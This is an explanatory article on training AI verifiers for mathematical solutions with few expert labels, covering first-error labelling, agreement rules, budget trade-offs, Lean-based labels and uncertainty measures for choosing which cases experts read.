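# Training AI verifiers with few expert labels by asking about the most uncertain cases

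## What a verifier is and why expert labels are scarce

A verifier is an AI model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct. The solutions usually come from another AI model, called the policy model, and much of the published work concerns mathematics. A verifier learns from examples that someone competent has already marked. For hard mathematics, an expert marks each solution by reading it line by line, which is slow and expensive. Some teams therefore use the partly trained verifier to help choose which solutions the experts read. The verifier checks each solution several times, and the experts label the solutions on which its verdicts disagree. The team then retrains the verifier on the new labels and repeats the process.

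Verifiers have three main uses. One is to pick the best of several attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model write 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with more attempts up to about 400 per problem, then fell, probably because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a mathematics verifier from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Outcome-based Process Verifier, to weight votes among several solutions. A policy model wrote 8 solutions to each problem, OPV checked each solution 16 times, and each solution's answer got a vote weighted by the share of checks it passed. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school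 competition, this raised one mid-sized policy model's accuracy from 63.8% with a plain majority vote to 68.0%.

Verifiers can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which scores each output and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof-writing model on the scores their verifier gave its proofs. The system used a lot of compute at test time and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. If a verifier accepts flawed outputs, the model trained on its scores can learn to produce them.

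The remaining use is cleaning data. Wu and colleagues ran OPV eight times on each of 674,000 worked solutions that had passed only a check of the final answer. OPV flagged errors in at least six of the eight runs for 53,700 of them. Experts read 50 of these flagged solutions and agreed that 44 were flawed, which implies that about 7.0% of the whole collection is flawed. This is a lower bound because it excludes flawed solutions that OPV missed.

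### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The cheapest way to judge a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key. An outcome verifier does only this. A process verifier examines the steps. Suppose a square garden has sides of 4 metres, the question is how many metres of fence go round it, and a model answers:

- Step 0: Each side of the garden is 4 metres long.
- Step 1: The distance round a square is its side multiplied by itself.
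- Step 2: 4 × 4 = 16, so the fence is 16 metres long.

The final answer of 16 is correct, so an outcome verifier accepts the solution. But step 1 is false because its rule gives the area, which equals the perimeter only when the side is 4. For a garden with 5-metre sides, the same rule gives 25, but the perimeter is 20.

On hard problems, solutions with the right final answer often contain a false step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were right. They found a false step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which goes up to olympiad level. The solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models may make such errors less often.

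*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that checking answers needs fewer labels when only the final answer matters, and recommended feedback on the steps when the reasoning must also be sound. A proof may have no final number to check, which leaves little choice but to check the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of training on harder problems. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, its step-trained verifier picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for its answer-trained verifier. The two had learned from different data, but the step-trained verifier also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

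OPV is a process verifier. Recent policy models reason at length, with false starts and recalculations, so a second model first condenses each solution into a short series of steps. OPV and the human experts read only the condensed version.

### The first-error label

Experts can record their judgement of a solution with *n* steps as a single number: the index of the first wrong step, counting from 0 to *n* − 1, or −1 if every step is right. The fence solution gets the label 1 because its second step is the first wrong one. A verifier accepts a solution by outputting −1 and rejects it by outputting the index of the step it judges to be the first wrong one.

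Zheng and colleagues stop labeling at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. Step 2 of the fence solution is correct arithmetic based on a false rule, and experts could disagree about whether to mark it wrong. Lightman and colleagues add that, without an answer key, an expert has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking where that mistake occurs takes little extra work.

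A weakness of the first-error convention is that the first error in a long proof is often trivial. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording the first *fatal* error and listing the repairable ones separately. In one of its examples, a model tries to prove that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up a sign convention, which a reader could fix in a line. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which invalidates the argument. *AdvancedMathBench* therefore records 9, whereas a strict first-error label would be 5. OPV's labelling rules have a similar effect because they let small, easily corrected flaws pass.

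### Measuring a verifier

Suppose experts have labelled 100 solutions and found 80 valid and 20 invalid, and a verifier then judges the same 100.

| Expert label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (−1) | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Invalid (0 or higher) | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that the verifier accepts, here 76/80 or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects, here 8/20 or 40%. Overall accuracy is 84%, even though the verifier accepts 12 of the 20 invalid solutions.

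Two summary scores go by similar names. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that really are valid (76/88, or 86%), and recall is another word for TPR. Here F1 comes to 90%. The other score replaces precision with TNR:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

It is 56% for the same verifier. A verifier that accepted everything would still have an F1 of 89% on these solutions, but a balanced F1 of zero.

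The names vary from paper to paper. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "Balanced F1" for the formula above. Zheng and colleagues call their version "F1", and give credit on a flawed solution only if the verifier names the right step. Wu and colleagues report the ordinary F1, based on precision and recall. Their main result is 83.1 on OPV-Bench, a test set of about 2,200 expert-labelled solutions. Roughly half of those are valid, so a verifier that accepted every solution would score about 67.

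Real verifiers can be as lopsided as the one in the table. Kong and colleagues tested leading models of mid-2026 on 888 model-written proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 54.4. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 76.0. These figures overstate the models' ability, because a verifier can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When the team also graded the explanations, GPT-5.5's TNR dropped from 73.3% to 55.1%.

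How much a low TNR costs depends on how rare valid solutions are. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work this out for a setting in which experts review everything the verifier accepts. If a fraction *p* of all candidates is valid, the number of reviews for each valid solution that reaches the experts is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p \cdot \text{TPR}}$$

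If *p* = 5%, the TPR is 95% and the TNR is 40%, experts read 13 solutions for each valid one they find. Raising the TNR to 80% reduces that to 5.

### Why experts cannot label everything

Reading every step of a solution takes a long time. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of human work on Hard2Verify, a test set of 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. That is about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. For OPV, Wu and colleagues eventually collected labels for more than 40,000 solutions, and three experts read each one independently. At the Hard2Verify rate, this would have taken 100,000 hours. The real figure was probably much lower, since many of OPV's problems are easier and its annotators only had to find the first error, but few projects could pay for even a fraction of those 100,000 hours.

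Experts also don't always agree. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the flawed solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the grade-school ones but only 47.8% of the harder ones from Omni-MATH. Labels take the most work on hard problems, where a verifier also has the most to learn.

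Better policy models make labelling harder. Shao and colleagues found that manual labelling took longer as problems grew harder and errors subtler. Wu and colleagues note that most reasoning models now score above 90 at telling whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error, which they attribute to the elementary mistakes of the older models that wrote the solutions. One process verifier scored 78.3 at locating the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which uses newer solutions. Weaker verifiers marked nearly every step in Hard2Verify as correct. Nie and colleagues ran their verifier on 11 research mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes.

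AI models can produce solutions faster than any group of experts can read them, and a reinforcement learning run generates far too many to check by hand.

Some teams get cheaper labels from models instead of experts. They either restart a policy model from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer, or ask a stronger model to act as judge. Wu and colleagues object that the first method adds noise and bias, and that the second limits the verifier to what its teacher can do. The best evidence that labels can be made without experts comes from Shao and colleagues, who replaced human annotation entirely in their last two training iterations. Their system generated many critiques of each proof and then checked whether the errors in those critiques were real, and the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement. But the system had first learned from proofs and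 critiques that experts had scored, and the procedure set aside proofs it could not settle, to be discarded or sent to an expert.

### Letting the verifier help choose

When there is only enough money to label some examples, active learning uses the model being trained to help choose which ones. In pool-based active learning, the examples come from an existing unlabelled collection, called the pool. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples the current model is least sure about. Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced the method in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* to sort newswire headlines into categories, some of which covered fewer than one headline in a thousand. A random sample of 500 headlines would usually contain no example of such a category. They started with three known examples, used the program to estimate the probability that each headline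 belonged to the category, labelled four headlines with probabilities close to 0.5, retrained the program, and repeated this 249 times. The method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to be equally effective. Much of that gain probably came from the rarity of the categories, and flawed solutions are far more common in a pool of hard mathematics. Lewis and Gale also warned that a single classifier tends to underestimate its own uncertainty. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty sampling to process verifiers, using labels from a stronger model instead of human experts.

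Wu and colleagues kept the experts. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Build a pool. The team collects problems, has policy models write several solutions to each, and divides the solutions into numbered steps. Nothing in the pool has a label yet.
2. Run the current verifier several times on each case. Every run ends in a first-error index, and the runs can differ because the model writes each check with some randomness.
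3. Choose cases. Most are those on which the runs disagree, as measured by a consistency score. A smaller share are cases on which the runs agree, in case the verifier is confidently wrong.
4. Get expert labels. The experts give each chosen case a first-error index and a short reason.
5. Train the verifier on the labels. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains it on written checks that reached the expert's conclusion. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has it write new checks and rewards each one by comparing its index with the expert's.
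6. Return to step 2 with the retrained verifier, for as long as the annotation budget lasts, meaning the amount of expert labelling the project can pay for.

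## Preparing the cases and the labelling rules

Wu and colleagues settled the pool of cases and the definition of an error before their first round of selection. A verifier can only pick cases already in the pool, and experts need to agree on what counts as an error to label those cases consistently.

### OPV's pool

About 1,000 of the problems came from the Putnam and the USA Mathematical Olympiad, about 10,000 from the forum Art of Problem Solving, and about a million from open datasets such as NuminaMath. They range from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. The team removed multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and true/false questions, because a model can get those right by guessing. That left proofs and open-ended calculations. The team also removed any problem that matched one in the main public test sets, word for word or in meaning. ProcessBench takes its problems from four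 of those sets, so without this step OPV could have been trained on its test questions.

Models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families then wrote 8 to 12 solutions to each problem. Different solutions to one problem take different routes and go wrong in different places. When a problem has both valid and invalid solutions, the verifier also can't learn to judge a solution from the problem alone. A million problems would yield about ten million solutions, of which the experts labelled well under 1%. The pool contains only the kinds of error that these models make, and no selection rule can fix that.

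### Rewriting long reasoning as short steps

Reasoning models write out long working and then a short summary of it. Wu and colleagues first tried to use the summaries, but these left out crucial intermediate steps, and better prompts didn't help. Instead, they told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite the full working, keeping every calculation and case analysis and aiming for 5 to 15 steps. The rewritten solutions in OPV's test set average about seven steps. An expert can read them much faster than pages of false starts, and the verifier, which checks each case several times, has less text to process.

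The risk is that the rewritten solution differs from the original in a way that matters. A summary can add a gap. When experts checked 50 of the solutions that OPV had flagged in its data-cleaning test, two of the six false alarms came from summaries that had left a hole in a correct argument. (To save money, the team had used the policy model's own summaries there.)

A summary can also hide a gap, which is harder to notice. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 required a solution with no logical gaps but forbade new content. They also called the text to be rewritten a "standard solution", which suggests it is correct. Instructions like these may lead a model to repair a faulty step without flagging it. The expert's label would still be right for the rewritten text, which is all OPV reads, so the training data would still be sound. The harm would come later, if someone took OPV's approval to mean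 that the original reasoning was correct. A team can estimate how often this happens by having experts compare a few dozen originals with their rewritten versions.

Methods that rewrite less are less likely to change a solution's content. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked a model only to move the paragraph breaks, and the model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of solutions. Kong and colleagues told the policy models to write their proofs in marked steps from the start, which makes rewriting unnecessary.

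### OPV's labelling rules

The three experts work independently, each with the problem, a reference solution and the numbered steps. They do not count a step as wrong if it is imperfect but easy to correct in two or three sentences. The team keeps the label only if all three find the solution correct, or if at least two find an error and place it within two steps of each other.

| Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Result |
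|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Kept as valid |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | Kept as invalid |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | Discarded |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Discarded, although all three reject it |

The two-step window exists because some errors spread over several steps. Experts often disagree about exactly where an error occurs. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently read the same 180 model-written solutions to university exercises. They agreed on whether the solution was valid in 89.4% of cases. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and steps at most one apart 76.9% of the time. A rule requiring both to name the same step would have discarded nearly half of the solutions that both rejected.

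Under OPV's rule, a solution counts as valid only if all the experts agree, but an invalid label can stand even if one expert dissents. In the part of OPV's test set drawn from high-school competitions, all three experts agreed on 85.4% of the flawed solutions, and two of the three agreed on the rest. These figures cover only the cases the rule kept, so they don't show how many it removed.

### First error or whole proof

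Kong and colleagues ask more of the experts who label AdvancedMathBench. Each expert reads the whole proof, marks fatal and recoverable errors separately, writes an assessment and suggests corrections. Errors after the fatal one need no label because the argument has already failed.

The two sets of rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same proof. A proof whose only error is a sign slip that a reader could fix in a line is valid under OPV's rules. Kong and colleagues score this proof as incorrect, because they call a proof fully correct only if it has no errors of either kind. Pandit and colleagues are stricter still in Hard2Verify, where experts label every step and mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake.

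Much of the disagreement between verifiers and experts is about whether a flaw counts as an error. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and in 94 of those cases it had objected to something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. If a team doesn't write down which flaws count as errors, each expert will label by their own taste, and the verifier will learn a mixture of their standards.

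First-error labels suit large collections of short solutions, where the team wants many labels and will train the verifier by comparing two numbers. Whole-proof labels suit long, advanced proofs and training that rewards the verifier for its explanation as well as its verdict. Whole-proof labels take more expert effort per case, but the extra detail can be reused. Kong and colleagues collected only about 2,000 labels for training, then used the experts' suggested corrections to repair flawed proofs, which gave them about 1,200 more valid examples.

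Teams also differ in what they show experts. Kong and colleagues show them several model-written assessments of the proof, with a warning not to trust these by default, while Fang and colleagues hide all automatic judgements. Hiding them is safer when the labels will train a verifier, because an expert who follows a model's mistaken assessment passes the mistake on to the verifier.

### What happens to disputed cases

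A verifier's runs can disagree for two reasons. The verifier may lack the mathematics to judge a step, in which case an expert's label teaches it something. Or the step may lie on the border between a flaw and an error, in which case the experts are likely to disagree too. Selecting cases by uncertainty picks up both kinds. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), citing earlier work by Du and Ling, points out that more uncertain examples are more likely to be labelled wrongly, so a method that selects them also collects more label noise.

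An agreement rule removes much of this noise, but it removes useful cases too. Suppose that each expert has an even chance of noticing a certain subtle error, independently of the others, and that those who notice it name the same step. (These figures are assumptions for illustration.) Then:

- in 50% of such cases, at least two experts notice the error and the label is right;
- in 37.5%, only one notices it and the rule discards the case;
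- in 12.5%, nobody notices it and the flawed solution enters the training set as valid.

For an obvious error that each expert catches 90% of the time, the rule discards only 2.7% of cases. It discards the subtle error about 14 times as often, even though the selection was meant to find subtle errors. OPV spends most of its labelling budget on uncertain cases, and the project also pays for the readings it discards. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues also filter out highly ambiguous cases that even experts find difficult.

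*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated the effect of keeping noisy labels, using a simple classifier on three small datasets about tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A program flipped some of the labels, either at random or mostly on the hard cases. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumour data, concentrating the wrong labels on hard cases cut this advantage by roughly one point compared with the same rate of random errors, but it had no such effect on the other two datasets. Even with 30% of labels wrong on average, uncertainty sampling did no worse than random choice overall. This suggests that some noise is tolerable, but the classifier was trained on at most 120 labels and is much simpler than a language model that checks proofs, so the result may not carry over.

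Instead of discarding doubtful cases, a team can add readers, as Zheng and colleagues did, or send the cases to discussion and adjudication, as Kong and colleagues do. *ProofBench*, a set of graded proofs described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), is a compromise between using one reader and using several. Two experts first graded 108 solutions and discussed their disagreements to refine the grading rules. Two experts then independently graded more than 40% of the solutions, and the team flagged any pair of grades more than one point apart. Discussing disagreements early can improve the rules, so that fewer later cases are ambiguous.

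### A worked budget

Suppose a project puts 5,000 cases through OPV's three-expert rule and each reading takes ten minutes. The 15,000 readings would take 2,500 expert hours and cost $150,000 at an assumed $60 an hour.

Ten minutes may be optimistic. Pandit and colleagues report 2.5 hours per solution for one annotation and three reviews, or about 38 minutes per pass if all four take equally long. At that pace, the same 15,000 readings would take more than 9,000 hours.

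With one reader per case, the 2,500 hours would produce 15,000 labels. The share that would be wrong can be estimated from Fang and colleagues' study, in which the two experts disagreed about validity in 10.6% of cases. If both make mistakes equally often and independently, each is wrong about 5.6% of the time, since 2 × 0.056 × 0.944 ≈ 0.106. The table applies this rate to four ways of allocating the same 15,000 readings, and assumes that half of the solutions are valid.

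| Design | Cases read | Labels kept | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 15,000 | 15,000 | about 840 |
| One reader, with 30% of cases read twice and a third expert settling disagreements | 11,300 | 11,300 | about 475 |
| Two readers, with a third expert settling disagreements | 7,100 | 7,100 | about 65 |
| Three readers, OPV's rule | 5,000 | at most 4,600 | at most 25 |

The second design is close to the one Fang and colleagues used. Reading 30% of cases twice removes few errors, but it lets the team estimate how common they are. The third design looks like the best choice for training data because it yields 50% more labels than OPV's rule, and fewer than 1% of them are wrong. OPV's rule gives the cleanest labels, but on these assumptions it skews the training set towards invalid examples. It discards about 15% of the valid solutions and only about 1% of the invalid ones,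 because one mistaken objection is enough to rule out a valid solution.

These error counts are probably all too low for a project that selects uncertain cases. Experts make more mistakes on hard solutions, and they tend to miss the same things, which makes extra readers less effective at catching errors. But with only one reader per case, the team can't see where experts disagree, so it can't filter out the ambiguous cases later. Extra readers matter most for test sets. If 5.6% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect verifier would score only about 94%, and the team could not tell it from a slightly worse one.

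### Labels from models and proof checkers

A strong model can label a solution for a small fraction of what an expert costs. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, review each solution eight times against a reference solution, and rejected the solution if any review found an error. These verdicts matched the experts' in 85.9% of cases, not far below the 89.4% agreement between two experts. But the match rate differed greatly between cases where the eight reviews agreed and cases where they split.

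| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Experts accepted | Experts found a substantive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

When a single review objected, the experts still accepted the solution about two times in three, so rejecting it was usually a mistake, but accepting it would have been wrong 30% of the time. The model's labels are therefore least reliable on the split cases, the ones uncertainty sampling selects. Model labels can save expert time on the rest of the pool, although even a unanimous acceptance was wrong 7.5% of the time.

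A formal proof checker is a different kind of labeller, since it applies fixed rules and never guesses. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used it to label 10,634 proofs, with 152,005 steps, without any human annotation. They started from about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements. The procedure has two stages:

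1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof as numbered steps. Each step consists of a sentence in ordinary language and a matching line of Lean code. The model gets one attempt and never sees Lean's response, because it might otherwise repair the errors that the team wants to collect.
2. Lean checks the code. If a line fails, a second model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code, and it may try once to repair the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.

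The verifier trains only on the ordinary-language sentences and their labels.

Lean's acceptance of a proof is much more reliable than its rejection. The team had Claude Opus 5 audit 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the procedure had marked correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. Many of those failures came from the Lean code, so the team removed every proof whose first failure belonged to a code-related category. The remaining labels are still noisy. In the two most common categories of mathematical error, which the team kept, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. No human checked those verdicts, so some may be Opus 5's mistakes.

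Verifiers trained on these labels still did well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the same small model the same amount of training on either LeanPRM or PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' large set of human step labels. The LeanPRM version did better on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, where it scored 72.8 against 63.1. However, LeanPRM consists of proofs and PRM800K consists of solutions to short-answer problems, so the comparison does not show that Lean's labels are better than human ones.

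The LeanPRM version scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. The team suspects that a difference in labelling rules caused this, but has not tested it directly. Lean rejects any step that the argument doesn't justify, while ProcessBench's experts accept a missing justification unless it affects the solution's validity. A verifier trained on Lean's labels will therefore mark errors too early by ProcessBench's standard.

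Lean can replace experts only where someone has already written the theorem in formal language and a model can write the proof in both Lean and ordinary prose at once. Two existing collections supplied 98% of LeanPRM's theorems, which are mostly about algebra, inequalities and number theory. The solutions in OPV's pool are in ordinary prose with no Lean code, so labelling them with Lean would first require translating every step faithfully.

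## Measuring uncertainty and choosing which cases to label

Once the pool and labelling rules are set, the current verifier checks each solution, and a formula turns the results into an uncertainty score. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same solutions in opposite orders.

### OPV's consistency score

Wu and colleagues run the current verifier *N* times on each solution. Every run ends in a first-error index, with −1 for acceptance. The consistency score is the share of runs that give the most common index:

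$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat{\ell}_j=\ell\right]$$

Here $\hat{\ell}_j$ is the index from run *j*, and the bracket equals 1 when that index is $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. If eight runs give −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, the most common index is −1, which appears three times, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. The formula doesn't use the written explanations, so two runs that return step 3 for different reasons count as agreeing.

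A low score means high uncertainty. Cases counted as uncertain if they scored below 0.25 in the first stage or below 0.5 in the second. Wu and colleagues raised the threshold to capture subtler errors as the verifier improved. A better verifier probably also gives more consistent answers, so a fixed threshold would have selected fewer and fewer cases.

The effect of a 0.25 threshold depends on the number of runs, which Wu and colleagues do not report for this step. With eight runs, a solution scores below 0.25 only if all eight give different indices. A seven-step solution has eight possible indices, and a verifier that picked among them at random would give eight different ones about once in 400 tries. With 16 runs of the same random verifier, the solution would score below 0.25 about 21% of the time. A team that uses the published thresholds should first score a small sample and count how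 many cases fall below them.

The runs also take a lot of computation. OPV's pool holds roughly ten million solutions, so eight runs on each would mean about 80 million written checks. A team with less computing power can score a random sample of the pool, as long as the sample is much larger than the number of cases experts will label.

### Whether there is an error, and where

Runs can disagree about whether a solution is valid or about where its first error lies, and the consistency score mixes the two. Kong and colleagues instead use the entropy of repeated verification outcomes. Entropy measures how evenly a set of outcomes is spread. If the outcomes are acceptance and rejection, and the verifier accepts in a share *a* of its runs, the entropy in bits is

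$$H = -a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This verdict entropy is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they split evenly. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues ran an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, several times on each proof. They dropped problems whose proofs it consistently accepted, since those problems were probably easy, and removed proofs that were trivial to judge. They sent the experts plausible proofs on which the verdicts varied. They used the same rule to pick proofs for training the verifier, and many of those proofs were flawed, so the labels were skewed towards rejection.

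The table shows both measures for four vote patterns. Location entropy is the entropy of the steps that the rejecting runs name, multiplied by the share of runs that reject. Verdict entropy and location entropy add up to the entropy of the full index.

| Votes in eight runs | Consistency score | Below 0.25? | Below 0.5? | Verdict entropy | Location entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 "correct", 1 for step 3 | 0.875 | No | No | 0.54 | 0 |
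| 4 "correct", 4 for step 3 | 0.5 | No | No | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 "correct", 2 for step 2, 2 for step 3, 1 for step 5 | 0.375 | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 each for steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.25 | No | Yes | 0 | 2.00 |

When half the verifier's runs judge a solution "correct" and half place an error at step 3, the runs are evenly split on whether the solution is valid. Verdict entropy ranks this case first, but OPV's rule leaves it out even at the higher threshold of 0.5, because each answer's share of the votes is exactly 0.5 and the rule requires a share below the threshold. When the votes scatter over steps 2 to 5, every run rejects the solution, so verdict entropy ranks the case last, but OPV's rule selects it in the second stage.

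Verdict entropy weakly predicts when a verifier is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 2024 model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, judge 1,152 solution steps that humans had already labelled. For each step, the model gave one verdict with little randomness, then wrote ten checks with more randomness. The team computed the verdict's entropy over the ten checks, weighting each check by the probability the model gave to that check's conclusion. A wrongly judged step had higher entropy than a correctly judged one in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

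Using plain vote counts instead of probabilities made the measure worse. A measure based only on how probable the checks' wording was, without grouping them by verdict, did worse than chance. Two checks can reach the same conclusion in very different words, and that variety is little indication of whether the conclusion is right.

### What OPV's thresholds leave out

Under OPV's printed thresholds, the uncertain share of the batch never includes a solution that the verifier accepts in at least half of its runs. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the formula. If the verifier accepts a solution in a share *a* of its runs, the index −1 gets that share of the votes. The most common index gets at least as many, so the consistency score is at least *a*, which is 0.5 or more for these solutions.

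At the first-stage threshold of 0.25, the verifier has rejected every chosen case in more than three quarters of its runs. No single step gets a quarter of the votes either, so those rejections are spread across at least four different steps, and the uncertainty is mostly about where the error lies.

The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 would make no sense if the score came from accept-or-reject verdicts. The more common of two verdicts always has at least half the votes, so no case would fall below either threshold.

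This selection usefully finds valid solutions that the verifier keeps rejecting for a different reason each time, and flawed solutions in which the verifier can't find the error. But it misses flawed solutions that the verifier accepts in, say, 60% of its runs. These cases matter a great deal because most open reasoning models accept too many solutions when used as verifiers, as Wu and colleagues themselves observe.

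Disagreement about location is also partly a matter of convention. Even experts often name different steps, so OPV's labelling rule has a two-step window. The consistency score, however, counts votes for steps 3 and 4 as full disagreement. If eight votes are split evenly among steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, the score is 0.25. With the two-step window it would be 0.75, because six of the eight votes fall within two steps of each other.

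A team that mainly wants correct verdicts should therefore rank cases by verdict entropy and use location entropy to break ties. A team that wants the verifier to locate the error, for example to guide a policy model's revisions, has more reason to keep OPV's score. Wu et al. and Kong et al. each use one measure, and neither group compares the two on the same pool.

### Many prediction heads on one model

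Duan and colleagues avoid repeated runs. Their verifier, ActPRM, reads a solution once and gives the probability that each step is correct, without writing out a check. To measure uncertainty from that single reading, they put many small prediction heads on one shared language model. Each head is a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a step into a probability. The heads start from different random values, and a training penalty keeps them near those values so that they don't all learn the same answer. Performance rose with the number of heads and levelled off at about 32.

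For step *i*, let $\mu_i$ be the mean of the heads' probabilities and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. The step counts as uncertain if

$$\max(\mu_i,\,1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma_i > 0.005$$

The mean shows how close the verifier is to the boundary between "correct" and "wrong", and the spread shows how much the heads disagree. The rule looks at steps only up to and including the first predicted error, which is the first step with a mean below 0.5. One uncertain step in that stretch is enough to send the whole solution for labelling. These three solutions, with invented figures, show how the rule works:

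| Mean for each step | Spread for each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.60 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.040 | Skipped: the heads confidently place an error at step 2, and the rule ignores step 3 |
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.002 | Chosen: the mean at step 1 is too far from certainty |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.001, 0.009, 0.002 | Chosen: the heads disagree at step 1 |

Every mean is above 0.5, so ActPRM would accept both of the chosen solutions. Its rule can therefore select a solution for annotation even when the verifier leans towards accepting it, which OPV's thresholds rule out.

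The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.005 make it easy for a solution to count as uncertain. It does so even if the verifier is 94% sure about one step and certain about all the others. Longer solutions are also more likely to be chosen because they have more steps. If each step had an independent 10% chance of counting as uncertain, the rule would choose 27% of three-step solutions and 65% of ten-step ones. When Duan and colleagues applied the rule to about a million solutions, it kept 53% of them. That suits a project whose labels come from another model, since the aim is to skip the easy half. A project that pays experts can afford to label only a tiny part of its pool, so it would need a much looser definition of certainty or, more simply, a ranking from most to least uncertain.

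Duan and colleagues found that combining the two tests worked better than using either alone. The mean misses steps where the heads average 97% but differ noticeably, and the spread misses steps where all the heads output 70%.

### Doubt that labels can and cannot remove

A verifier's runs can disagree because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the case is borderline (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels can remove the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. For example, if half of all qualified experts would accept an unproved lemma as standard and half would not, collecting more labels will not resolve the disagreement.

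Entropy doesn't distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which labels can't remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which they can. Duan and colleagues call their mean test aleatoric and their spread test epistemic, but a mean of 0.6 can come from either source. Adding the mean test improved the verifier, which suggests that labels could remove some of the doubt it found. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought on what counts as aleatoric. One includes any doubt that would remain even with the best possible model of a given type. The other objects that a better type of model might remove some of that doubt.

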